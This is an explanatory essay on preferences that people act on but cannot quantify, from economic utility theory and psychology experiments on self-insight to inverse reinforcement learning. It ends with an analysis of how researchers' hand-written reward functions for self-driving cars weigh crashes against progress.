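# Preferences that people act on but cannot put into numbers, and how machines learn them from behaviour

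## What is a preference that people act on but cannot put into numbers?

People often trade one thing they value against another without being able to say at what rate they do it. A driver on a motorway constantly balances speed, distance to the car ahead, lane position and comfort, but would struggle to say how many seconds of travel time an extra metre of distance is worth. A traveller can choose between two detailed holiday itineraries without knowing how many euros she would pay for one more museum or one fewer connection. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1930s, because a theory of demand needs such rates whether or not consumers can report them. Computer scientists encountered it later, when they tried to specify goals for machines.

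In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) illustrated this problem for machine learning with highway driving. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the curb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly favours the middle lane and avoids changing lanes too often. To make a machine drive well by the usual method, an engineer would have to assign a weight to each of these aims. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did "not believe they can confidently specify a specific reward function" for the task. Teenagers learn to drive from demonstrations by parents and instructors, without being given such a function, and Abbeel and Ng proposed that machines learn the same way.

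Abbeel and Ng remark that the true aim of driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness". It is harder to write happiness as a function of the situations a car can be in, so that a learning algorithm can use it. Their informal evidence came from their own work on several robots and from conversations with engineers in industry, and they describe the practice of adjusting reward functions by hand until the machine behaves as desired. This is good evidence that specialists found the numbers hard to write down, but it doesn't show how well ordinary drivers and travellers can report their own weights, which psychologists have measured separately.

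### Utility, weights and trade-off rates

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. An *attribute* is a feature of an option that matters to the chooser, such as price, travel time or distance to the car ahead. A *weight* is the number by which one unit of an attribute raises or lowers utility. In the simplest case utility is a weighted sum,

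U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each x is the amount of one attribute and each w is its weight. A *trade-off rate* is how much of one attribute a person gives up for one unit of another, and it equals the ratio of the two weights.

An invented traveller's preferences can be described by weights of −1 for each euro, −60 for each connection and +25 for each museum. A direct trip at €400 with two museums has a utility of −400 + 50 = −350. A trip at €330 with one connection and three museums has a higher utility, −330 − 60 + 75 = −315, so she takes the cheaper trip. Her weights imply that she would pay up to €60 to avoid a connection and up to €25 for another museum. She may know none of these numbers and notice only that she likes the cheaper trip better.

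Abbeel and Ng apply the same sum to every moment of driving. They describe each situation by a list of features, such as whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane, and assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of those features. A *reward function* gives the utility gained at each step of a sequence of actions, and the driver tries to maximise the total over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

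A weighted sum is a simplification because it fixes one trade-off rate for all circumstances. An extra metre of following distance matters a great deal at five metres and hardly at all at a hundred. More generally, the trade-off rate between two attributes is the ratio of their *marginal utilities*, meaning the gain in utility from a little more of each, and this ratio can change with how much of each attribute there already is. People may struggle to say what a metre is worth partly because its value depends on the circumstances.

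### Ordering options and giving them numbers

Someone who prefers one itinerary to another has only ranked them. *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands's history of modern consumer theory, describes how Jevons, Walras, Menger and their contemporaries founded the theory in the 1870s on a utility that people feel as pleasure and pain and that has a definite size. Economists in the 1930s and 1940s dropped the idea that utility has a definite size and kept only the ranking.

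In 1934, Hicks and Allen used an arithmetical example to show why people cannot put such preferences into numbers. Suppose a person ranks five positions from worst to best. An economist may number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, because any increasing series fits everything the person does equally well. So a traveller is not at fault if she cannot say that Lisbon gives her 16 units of utility, because nothing in her behaviour would make 16 right and 4 wrong.

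Trade-off rates stay the same under this renumbering. If V = f(U) for some increasing function f, each marginal utility of V is the corresponding marginal utility of U multiplied by f′(U). A trade-off rate is the ratio of two marginal utilities, so this factor cancels. The traveller who would pay €60 to avoid a connection would pay €60 under every numbering. A person can therefore be right or wrong about their own trade-off rates, which are the main thing that people act on and have trouble stating.

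Hicks and Allen's illustration concerns choices among outcomes that are certain, but driving involves risk. Almost every driver would rank arriving five minutes early above arriving on time, and arriving on time above a crash. That ranking doesn't determine whether to accept an extra one-in-a-million chance of a crash to save the five minutes. If the three outcomes have utilities of 1, 0 and −100,000, the expected gain from hurrying is about 0.9, so the driver hurries. If the last utility is −10,000,000 instead, the expected result is about −9, so the driver does not. Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, but they lead to different choices because the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes also matter when there is risk. Drivers cannot put numbers on those gaps either.

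### Stated and revealed preference

The missing numbers could come from *stated preferences* or *revealed preferences*. A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose. A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices imply they want, given some assumption about how they choose.

The idea of working from choices goes back to an article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in *Economica* in 1938. He observed that economists no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves, but they had kept the ratios of marginal utilities, which are trade-off rates. He extended the same doubt to these, writing that "many will argue we cannot know the behaviour of ratios of marginal utilities". He asked why anyone should believe in a particular pattern of ratios, except that it leads to plausible demand in the market. That defence would be circular, because the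 pattern was supposed to explain the demand.

Samuelson instead began with what people choose and required only that their choices be consistent. As Hands puts it, a person who chooses A when B is available would choose B only if A were not available. A traveller who books Lisbon when she could have booked Porto has revealed that she prefers Lisbon. If she books Porto the next month, when Lisbon is still on offer at a price she can afford, she breaks the rule, and no fixed ranking with Lisbon on top explains both choices. According to Econlib's short biography *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left them better or worse off.

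Historians disagree about how radical this was. Hands writes that the approach was originally meant to remove mental states such as preference and utility from consumer theory entirely. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviewed what Samuelson wrote as a doctoral student at Harvard and concluded that this familiar picture of him is misleading, because from about mid-1938 he favoured a theory of ordinal utility, which treats utility as a ranking. The disagreement affects whether a utility function estimated from choices is seen as a convenient summary of behaviour or as a description of something the chooser has in mind and may be unable to report. Samuelson's argument does not settle this, because it concerned what economists could justify and did not test what consumers know about themselves.

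Stated preferences need not be numerical. A traveller who marks twenty imaginary itineraries as acceptable or unacceptable is stating preferences, since she books nothing, and an analyst can calculate from her answers how much she minds a connection. People who cannot name a rate can therefore still give useful answers, except when asked for the rate itself.

### Three conditions that look alike

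At least three things could explain why a person cannot give a number, or gives one that does not match what they do.

A person may have a stable preference without knowing the numbers that describe it. For years, a driver may have left roughly the same gap to the car ahead at a given speed, closing it a little when late and widening it in rain. These choices are regular, but the driver cannot say how much safety they would give up to save a minute. Behaviour is then the natural source of evidence about the preference, because it contains the regularity that introspection misses.

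Misreporting is different because the person gives an answer, but it is wrong. A traveller may say that price hardly matters to her and then pick the cheapest itinerary nine times out of ten. She might want to seem generous, be mistaken about herself, or mean something different by "hardly matters". A wrong answer is more dangerous than no answer for anyone building a planning tool, because they would ask more questions about a missing weight but put a confidently stated one straight into the calculation.

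A preference may also not exist until someone asks about it. A traveller who has never compared a third museum with an afternoon on the beach will still choose one if a form requires it, and she may choose differently if the form shows the beach first. Designers of decision-support software commonly assume that people construct many of their preferences while deciding. If so, there is no earlier number to recover, and an estimated weight depends on how the questions were asked as much as on the traveller.

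An analyst can help tell these conditions apart by offering the same pairs of itineraries twice, some weeks apart, with the wording and order changed. Consistent choices suggest a preference the person cannot access if they cannot state a rate, or misreporting if they confidently stated a rate that the choices contradict. If the choices change with the wording, the preference was probably not settled. Random changes are weaker evidence of an unsettled preference, since a person with a stable preference will also waver when two trips are almost equally good.

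People sometimes seem not to know their own preferences when they only lack information about the options. A traveller who has to reach a city by early afternoon may be unable to name a preferred departure time because she does not know how long the journey takes, which a timetable would tell her. One person can also be in all three conditions at once, with a firm but unspoken dislike of connections, a false belief about how thrifty she is, and no view on museums.

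### Skill and preference

Drivers also have trouble explaining how they steer. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. The economist David Autor named this idea "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper on employment and used it to explain which tasks had resisted automation. Ordinary programming can automate a task only if somebody describes it completely and explicitly. People drive in traffic and recognise faces without knowing the rules they follow, so they cannot give such a description.

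The paradox fits steering better than it fits the balance of speed against risk. Steering is a skill, which means knowing how each movement of the wheel affects the car, while a preference is about which result to want, such as how much risk to accept to save a minute. Two drivers with equal control of a car may want quite different gaps from the car ahead, and a novice may want the same gap as her instructor but fail to hold it. More practice will improve the novice's steering, but it won't determine how she should weigh risk against time.

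An observer sees a person's preferences and skill mixed together. When a car runs close to the left edge of its lane, the driver may be steering badly or may like to stay clear of lorries on the right. Abbeel and Ng allow for such mistakes by assuming that the expert is trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it combines the driver's preferences with what the driver knows about handling the car. The reward function is meant to contain only the preferences. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed sequences of actions, is an attempt to separate preferences from skill.

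### Why a machine needs the numbers

A machine that acts for someone will face trade-offs that nobody listed in advance. Suppose a strike cancels the traveller's train while a booking program is managing her trip. A bus costs €90 and takes up an afternoon, while a flight costs €240 and saves the afternoon. She left no instructions about strikes, and she may never have faced this choice before. If the program has an estimate of how much an afternoon of her holiday is worth to her, it can compare that with the €150 difference and book. Otherwise it has to interrupt her or follow a rule set by its designer, and that rule will contain a rate for trading money against time, even if the designer didn't think of it that way.

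Copying her past behaviour would not be enough. Abbeel and Ng note that a robot arm can follow a demonstrated path, but a car that blindly repeated an expert's path would fail because the traffic is different each time. A policy learned from examples is more flexible than a recorded path, but *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even slight changes in the environment are likely to make it unusable, while the reward function carries over. On a wet road, a driver needs to brake at a different moment but dislikes collisions just as much. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes a similar point from economics and statistics, that a learned reward can be used to evaluate policies other than the observed one and changes to the setting in which people decide.

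This advantage is limited, because a reward function carries over only to choices that depend on the attributes it includes. A traveller's weights for price, connections and museums give no guidance about a ferry if she dreads seasickness. The weights also have to be approximately right when the trade-off is new, and Abbeel and Ng did not claim this for theirs. Their algorithm is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, but it may never recover the expert's reward function. That may be enough for a car on the kind of road where the expert drove.

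## Why do people struggle to report the weights behind their choices?

Psychologists test how well people know their own weights by comparing the weights people report with weights fitted to their choices. The results depend heavily on the task. People who have just made a hundred choices between rental homes, each with the same nine attributes in a table, can say quite accurately how much each attribute mattered. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists did worse in older studies, and some influences on choice go unnoticed by nearly everyone. Driving and planning a holiday lack most of the features that make the rental task easy to report on.

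### Early doubts about self-reports

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against trusting people's accounts of their choices. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

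Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people answer such questions by looking for a plausible cause. A fine knit sounds like a more plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings than the pair's place on the table. They found support in an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read an application for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each judgement.

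Participants' accounts of what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.14 for her sympathy, 0.11 for her flexibility and −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other people, who had never seen the application and only guessed how such facts would affect them, were about as accurate on every quality. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even the accurate reports came from common beliefs about what ought to matter.

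*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticised Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective and argued that their participants may have responded to what the experiments seemed to demand. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. The stockings experiment also reveals little about weights, because the stockings were identical and shoppers had no differences to weigh. A shopper could know exactly how much she cares about sheerness and price and still not notice that she tends to take the pair on the right when everything else is equal.

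Studies of professional judgement address the question more directly. In a typical study, a stockbroker assesses many companies described by a few indicators, such as growth potential and the earnings ratio, and then states how much she relied on each. A researcher uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce her assessments and compares them with the weights she stated. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971 and found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison.

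Nisbett and Wilson accepted that verdict but were more struck that almost all the studies also found some agreement between people's stated and actual weights, which they attributed to training. A broker has learned rules about what makes a stock sound, and she could recite them without recalling how she judged. To check this, they proposed asking each broker what weights a colleague uses. If her answer about the colleague predicted her own assessments as well as her stated weights did, her accuracy would be no evidence of self-knowledge. This distinction matters less to someone building a planning tool than to a psychologist, because the tool can use an accurate weight wherever it comes from.

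Doctors had similar trouble recognising their own habits. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out descriptions of their own prescribing from sets that also described their peers'. Some descriptions were based on what the doctors had said about themselves, and others on a statistical analysis of their decisions. The doctors were no better at recognising themselves in the descriptions based on their own statements than in those based on the analysis.

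When the weights a person states differ from the weights fitted to their judgements, the person may still be right. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes the comparison as two separate exercises, in which a statistician infers a rule from someone's judgements and the person describes the rule. Either exercise can go wrong. If the statistician assumes a weighted sum but the person decides in some other way, the person's accurate description may look like an error.

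### Renters and film-goers who knew their weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, designed a test that allowed for different ways of deciding. They recruited 300 American adults online for each study. In two studies people chose between imaginary homes to rent, and in another they chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Each person made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table with nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for films. People had to wait seven seconds before each choice, which encouraged them to read the table. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would be asked about it later.

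Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a 100-point scale from not caring at all to basing their choices entirely on it. They also ticked every attribute they had cared about and named the one they had used most, because someone who considers only one attribute has no graded weights to report.

The researchers then fitted six choice models to each person's decisions. A *choice model* is an assumption about how utilities determine the probability of each choice. One of the six used the ordinary weighted sum, and the other five used shortcuts, alone or in combination. A person using a shortcut might decide by a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute that counts, or note which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. The weighted sum best described only about 40% of participants. Earlier researchers had applied it to everyone,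 so some of the errors they found may have come from the model.

Within each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The results were as follows.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
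| Mean correlation without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Mean error per weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Share who correctly described their whole method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the two studies of homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% in the study of films. Most of them could name that attribute, which was enough for a near-perfect correlation. The average correlations are only slightly lower without them, so Morris and colleagues are right that these participants do not account for the whole result. The researchers also checked whether people merely knew which attributes they had ignored. When the analysis included only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

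People who choose by a single attribute have no rate at which they would trade it for another. A renter who always takes the larger home, for example, will not accept a smaller one for any improvement in the kitchen. About half the participants in the studies of homes chose this way, so their weights were easy to report even though they had no trade-off rates.

Reported weights can correlate highly with the weights implied by choices and still give trade-off rates that are far off. Suppose a renter's choices imply a weight of 0.8 on size and 0.2 on the kitchen, but she reports 0.8 and 0.33. Her only error is of average size, yet it lowers the ratio of size to kitchen from 4 to about 2.4. Her report would be accurate enough for a website to rank homes sensibly, but a program deciding how much extra rent a better kitchen is worth would need more precision.

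Decision scientists expected a much lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 researchers and students in the field and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44. Only three people predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The same experts predicted almost exactly how many participants would describe their whole method correctly, which was about one in three, compared with about one in six by chance.

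The researchers recruited observers to test whether people were only inferring their weights from their own behaviour. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, clicked the same options, and then reported that person's weights. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not. The observers' correlations were still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, at about 0.63 and 0.32. The original participants therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-knowledge, that a person's reports should be more accurate than an observer's.

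People might have done better than the observers without looking inward, for instance by remembering how they had chosen homes in the past. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of renting or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled the participant in age, sex and similar traits also did no better.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tested participants' attention and reasoning and gave them questionnaires about their self-insight, but none of these measures reliably predicted accuracy. A planning tool therefore could not find the reliable reporters by asking people how well they know themselves. Some of the variation is noise, because a correlation over nine attributes is a rough measure. The averages also describe fairly careful participants,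 since the researchers excluded between 16% and 22% of each sample for reasons such as inattention, failed comprehension questions or contradictory answers.

Results from other kinds of choice are less encouraging. In an undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), 471 people each made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes and then ranked the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that their choices implied was most important, when guessing would have given about 11%. Farber could not assign 53.8% of the participants to any systematic strategy. But the top attribute is hard to estimate from so few choices per person, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that measuring individual weights took a large number of choices. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that people know less about their tastes in food than about their tastes in homes,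 but it is a reason not to assume that the high correlations hold everywhere.

Poor knowledge of one's weights may also be associated with slightly worse choices. Cash and Oppenheimer (2023), in *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice*, had people choose between songs and then listen to three of them. People with a larger gap between the two sets of weights the method compares were more likely to have passed over a song they enjoyed more, though the correlation was only 0.20.

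### What driving and holidays lack

The table gave the renters nine attributes that could matter and left out everything else, so they had little need to work out for themselves what to consider. A driver has no such list. She may be responding to the gap ahead, how quickly it is closing, a lorry drifting in its lane or a passenger who has gone quiet, and she has to notice that one of these affects her before she can tell an interviewer how much weight she gives it. A table can also omit something that matters to the person choosing. A holiday website, for example, lists price and number of connections but not how tired the children will be on arrival.

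The renters also saw the same attributes vary over the same ranges a hundred times. By the end they knew what counted as a small home or a busy road, and they answered questions about their weights straight after choosing. Nisbett and Wilson thought delay was probably the main cause of inaccurate reports, because people forget what was in front of them and give stock explanations instead. Someone who books a summer holiday in January and discusses it in September has had eight months to forget the alternatives. A driver has a different problem, because she makes many small adjustments a minute and few feel like separate choices that she could later recall.

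Finally, the researchers told the renters to watch how they chose and made them wait before every answer, whereas a driver in traffic gets neither the instruction nor the delay. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that most real choices do not come in tables and that attributes may be harder to report when they are less explicit. They add that many repeated choices with little at stake may have pushed people towards simple strategies that are easy to describe. But they note that low stakes could equally have made people careless, and that participants with more complicated strategies still reported their weights fairly well.

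### Practised skill runs without words

Drivers are unaware of some of the steering movements they make. To change lanes, a driver turns the wheel towards the new lane, brings it back through the centre, turns it about as far the other way, and centres it again. The second turn is necessary because centring the wheel after the first stops the car from turning but leaves it pointing diagonally across the road.

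Wallis, Chatziastros and Bülthoff (2002), in *An Unexpected Role for Visual Feedback in Vehicle Steering Control*, asked experienced drivers to change lanes in a simulator without seeing the road. The drivers turned the wheel towards the new lane and then returned it to the centre, but left out the second turn, in the opposite direction, that straightens the car. On a real road they would have continued at an angle and driven off the edge. Drivers who can see the road make the second turn without difficulty. They respond to what they see from moment to moment, and have no accurate plan of the whole movement that they could carry out without seeing the road or describe to a learner.

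The drivers knew they wanted to be in the next lane and pointing straight ahead, so this experiment shows a lack of know-how rather than a lack of values.

Skill can make a weight harder to state. A driver who keeps her distance by responding to how large the car ahead looks, and how fast it appears to grow, may never think of the gap in metres or seconds. So she could recognise a gap that felt too small without being able to say what an extra metre is worth to her. Engineers who write driving rewards by hand have to express that feeling in units, and they have no more conscious access to it than she does.

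### A weight means nothing without a unit and a range

People often describe their priorities by saying that one thing is more important than another, without saying how much of one they would give up for a given amount of the other. Almost every driver would agree that safety is more important than speed, yet drives faster than the safest possible speed. This is consistent, because the driver is trading a very small amount of safety for a noticeable amount of time. Even "safety is ten times as important as speed" gives no trade-off rate unless the amounts of safety and speed are specified.

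Analysts often deal with units by rescaling each attribute so that its worst available value is 0 and its best is 1. The size of the weight on the rescaled attribute is then

size of weight over the range = size of weight per unit × (highest value − lowest value).

The answer now depends on which options are available. The traveller's utility falls by 1 for each euro and by 60 for each connection. If her options cost between €300 and €900 and have between zero and two connections, going from the most expensive trip to the cheapest is worth 600 to her and going from two connections to none is worth 120, so price is five times as important. If the fares instead lie between €400 and €460, with the same range of connections, the difference in price is worth only 60 and the difference in connections is still worth 120, so connections are twice as important. Her preferences have not changed, and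 she would still pay €60 to avoid a connection.

The reverse calculation is just as sensitive to the set of trips. If she tells a booking program that price is twice as important as connections, it will wrongly calculate that she would pay €150 to avoid a connection in the first set and, also wrongly, €15 in the second.

People could prevent these errors by adjusting their answers to the ranges. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested whether people do this by varying the ranges of the attributes and comparing the weights people gave. When the ranges changed, people adjusted their judgements of importance too little. They seem to have a general sense of how important price or comfort is, and to give much the same answer whatever the options are.

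Morris and colleagues mostly avoided this problem. Their participants had seen every attribute vary over its range many times, and the fitted models scaled each attribute to that range, so a question about how much someone had cared about size had a fairly definite meaning. A stranger who asks a traveller how much she cares about price gives her no range, so she struggles to answer partly because the question is incomplete.

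### Combinations multiply faster than anyone can value them

A traveller values the many parts of a holiday together. If a one-week trip has 15 time slots, such as mornings, afternoons and a few evenings, and each slot can hold any of 10 activities, there are 10¹⁵ possible itineraries. Reading them at one per second would take more than 30 million years, so no traveller could put a number on each.

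The problem would be much smaller if the value of each activity did not depend on the others. The traveller would then need one number for every activity in every slot, or 15 × 10 = 150 numbers, which would be tedious but possible to provide. But activities do affect each other. A second museum is worth less the day after the first, and a long lunch is worth more after a morning's walk than after a late breakfast. There are 105 ways to choose two slots out of 15, and 100 combinations of activities for each pair of slots, so allowing for every pairwise effect adds 10,500 numbers. Effects among three or more activities would add far more.

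Nobody has 10,500 such numbers in mind. A traveller can still say which of two complete itineraries she prefers, because she only has to compare two combinations. She might notice that one plan has three museums in a row and reject it for that reason, even if she has never had a view about museums in general.

The difficulty appears even in experiments with far fewer attributes. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared predictions from people's stated weights with predictions from a regression on their judgements. The study divided participants by how much their stated weights for one piece of information depended on another. The two sets of predictions agreed closely for people who described a rule close to a weighted sum, but strikingly less for the other group. Across the whole study, the regression reproduced people's judgements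 more accurately than their stated weights did.

The renters in Morris and colleagues' experiment coped with nine attributes partly by ignoring most of them, and the researchers still needed 100 choices per person to estimate the weights well. Their models also assumed that attributes do not interact. Their checks suggested this was not badly wrong for the homes and films, but it would be a poor assumption for a week of activities in one place with the same tired people.

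### Some preferences take shape during the asking

Sometimes the form of a question helps to create a person's preference. The causes so far assume that the person already has a preference but cannot express it in the form the question requires.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets with almost the same average return. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average return of $3.95. The riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average return of $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet when they saw the two together, but put a higher price on the riskier one when they priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, almost three-quarters of participants priced the riskier bet higher every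 time they had chosen the safer one.

If the prices reflect what the bets are worth to the person, no single utility function can explain both answers. A researcher would conclude from the choices that these people put a lot of weight on the chance of winning, but from the prices that they put a lot of weight on the size of the prize. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued from such evidence that logically equivalent ways of asking for a preference produce systematically different answers. His explanation relied on *compatibility*, the idea that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people naming one focus more on the dollars they could win. By the same reasoning, a traveller might weigh cost more heavily when naming the most she would pay for a trip than when choosing between two trips.

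Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that an irrelevant number could also change what people said they would pay. They showed students several products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost all the students ranked related products in the same order, offering more for the better of two wines and more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

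These students seemed to know which products they preferred but not what any of them was worth in dollars. The traveller who can rank two trips but cannot price either is in a similar position. Any price she gives may therefore be consistent with her other answers but still depend on the first figure she happened to see. The size of this effect is in doubt, however. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another of the paper's experiments, in which people set the payment they would want for listening to an annoying noise, and found a much smaller effect. Such effects may be one reason why surveys and markets can produce different values for the same thing.

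The economist Charles Plott interpreted such results differently. In 1979 he and David Grether had tried to show that preference reversals came from weak incentives or confusion, but the reversals persisted when they controlled for both. In a 1996 essay, Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*. On this view, people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are. Their first choices in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and partly random. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices become more consistent and come to reflect the preferences they already had.

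Plott's hypothesis predicts that reversals fade with experience, and some evidence supports this. Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in repeated auctions, where they could see the results and adjust, and the usual pattern of reversals became much weaker. This does not settle which view is right, because people who become consistent may have discovered an old preference or formed a new one. For example, a person whose first answer came from an arbitrary number could repeat it until it felt like her own preference.

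People get different amounts and kinds of practice with driving and with holidays. A commuter drives the same road hundreds of times a year and soon learns how a smaller gap to the car ahead feels, how often it makes her brake and how little time it saves, so her preference about gaps in ordinary traffic has had time to settle. But she may never have a crash, so she learns little from driving about how much a small change in the risk of one should count. A traveller who takes one long holiday a year may have a settled dislike of connections after dozens of flights. If she is considering her first safari, she has no experience of one to draw on, and what she thinks it is worth may depend on how the brochure presents it.

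## What happens when experts write a driving utility by hand?

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns to maximise the total. Engineers who train self-driving cars this way have to write a reward function that gives a weight to every attribute that matters, including crashes. Published research on these cars therefore shows which weights specialists choose when they have to choose them all.

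*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviews the reward functions in 19 papers. These include every paper on the subject that the team could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues on automated driving. The team examined ten of the functions closely. Only one of those ten papers had fully described its task, so the team got help from the original researchers for most of them.

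### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues compared two outcomes: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by the safety standards of real roads. Without it, the count is six out of eight.

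The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gave a car 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, according to Knox and colleagues. A car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route would finish with about 501 points, while a parked car would have none.

### The indifference point

Knox and colleagues' next test measures how much risk of a crash a function allows. Take a 10 km trip on which arriving is worth +10, staying parked is worth 0 and crashing halfway is worth −90. If p is the probability of arriving, setting off is worth 10p − 90(1 − p) on average. Staying parked is worth 0 for certain. The two are equal when

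10p − 90(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.9. This is the *indifference point*. If the chance of arriving is above 90%, the function ranks driving above staying parked, and if it is below 90%, the order reverses.

The next step turns the probability into a distance. At 90%, the car arrives nine times for each crash. The nine completed trips cover 90 km and the trip that ends in a crash adds 5 km, so the function is indifferent at 95 km per crash. The same calculation works for any three values:

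arrivals per crash = (value of parking − value of crashing) ÷ (value of arriving − value of parking).

Four of the functions that Knox and colleagues examined give these results.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Km per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, with a reward for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None, since a crash beats parking |
| City driving, with a reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None, since a crash beats parking |
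| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper's appendix prints −515.71. The formula beside it gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the reported 1.02 km.)

Of the nine functions, only the last two ranked parking above a guaranteed crash. The function for intersections allows one crash for every five successful crossings, and the function for crowds allows one for every 25 successful trips. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine functions, the one for crowds, allows a crash rate 2,000 times as high as that estimate.

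The comparison is rough because the human rates count crashes reported to the police on ordinary roads, while the car in the crowd moved at about walking pace on a 40-metre course. Its crash penalty grows with the square of its speed. But even if the car hit someone at 36 km/h and the other values stayed the same, the indifference point would be only about 45 km per crash, compared with roughly 2,000 km for the drunk teenagers. Knox and colleagues also had to guess some route lengths and speeds, and they left out the usual discount on later rewards, but they expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions.

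A car whose reward function sets a crash at −90 still gains by avoiding every crash it can avoid without losing reward elsewhere, so a low indifference point does not mean that the trained car will crash that often. The size of the penalty matters when the car has to give up something else for safety. Suppose driving faster on the 10 km trip is worth one extra point. Crashing scores 100 points less than arriving, so the faster drive has the higher expected reward as long as it raises the chance of a crash by less than about one percentage point, a trade few passengers would accept.

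### The number a careful designer would need

A designer might instead want the car to stay parked unless it can average at least 500,000 km per crash, or 50,000 trips of 10 km. If arrival is still worth +10 and parking 0, a crash has to be worth about −500,000. Few people would choose that pair of numbers unaided. In the functions that Knox and colleagues examined, most teams that set a fixed penalty for a crash chose one between 10 and 100 points.

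The figure looks less strange if each point is a dollar, so that arriving is worth $10 and a crash costs half a million dollars. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per life in 2020 when it priced small reductions in the risk of death. Knox and colleagues suggest writing the whole driving utility in money, so a designer can add fuel, delay and injury together without inventing a weight for each. Someone would still have to find out what people would pay for a smoother ride or a lower risk.

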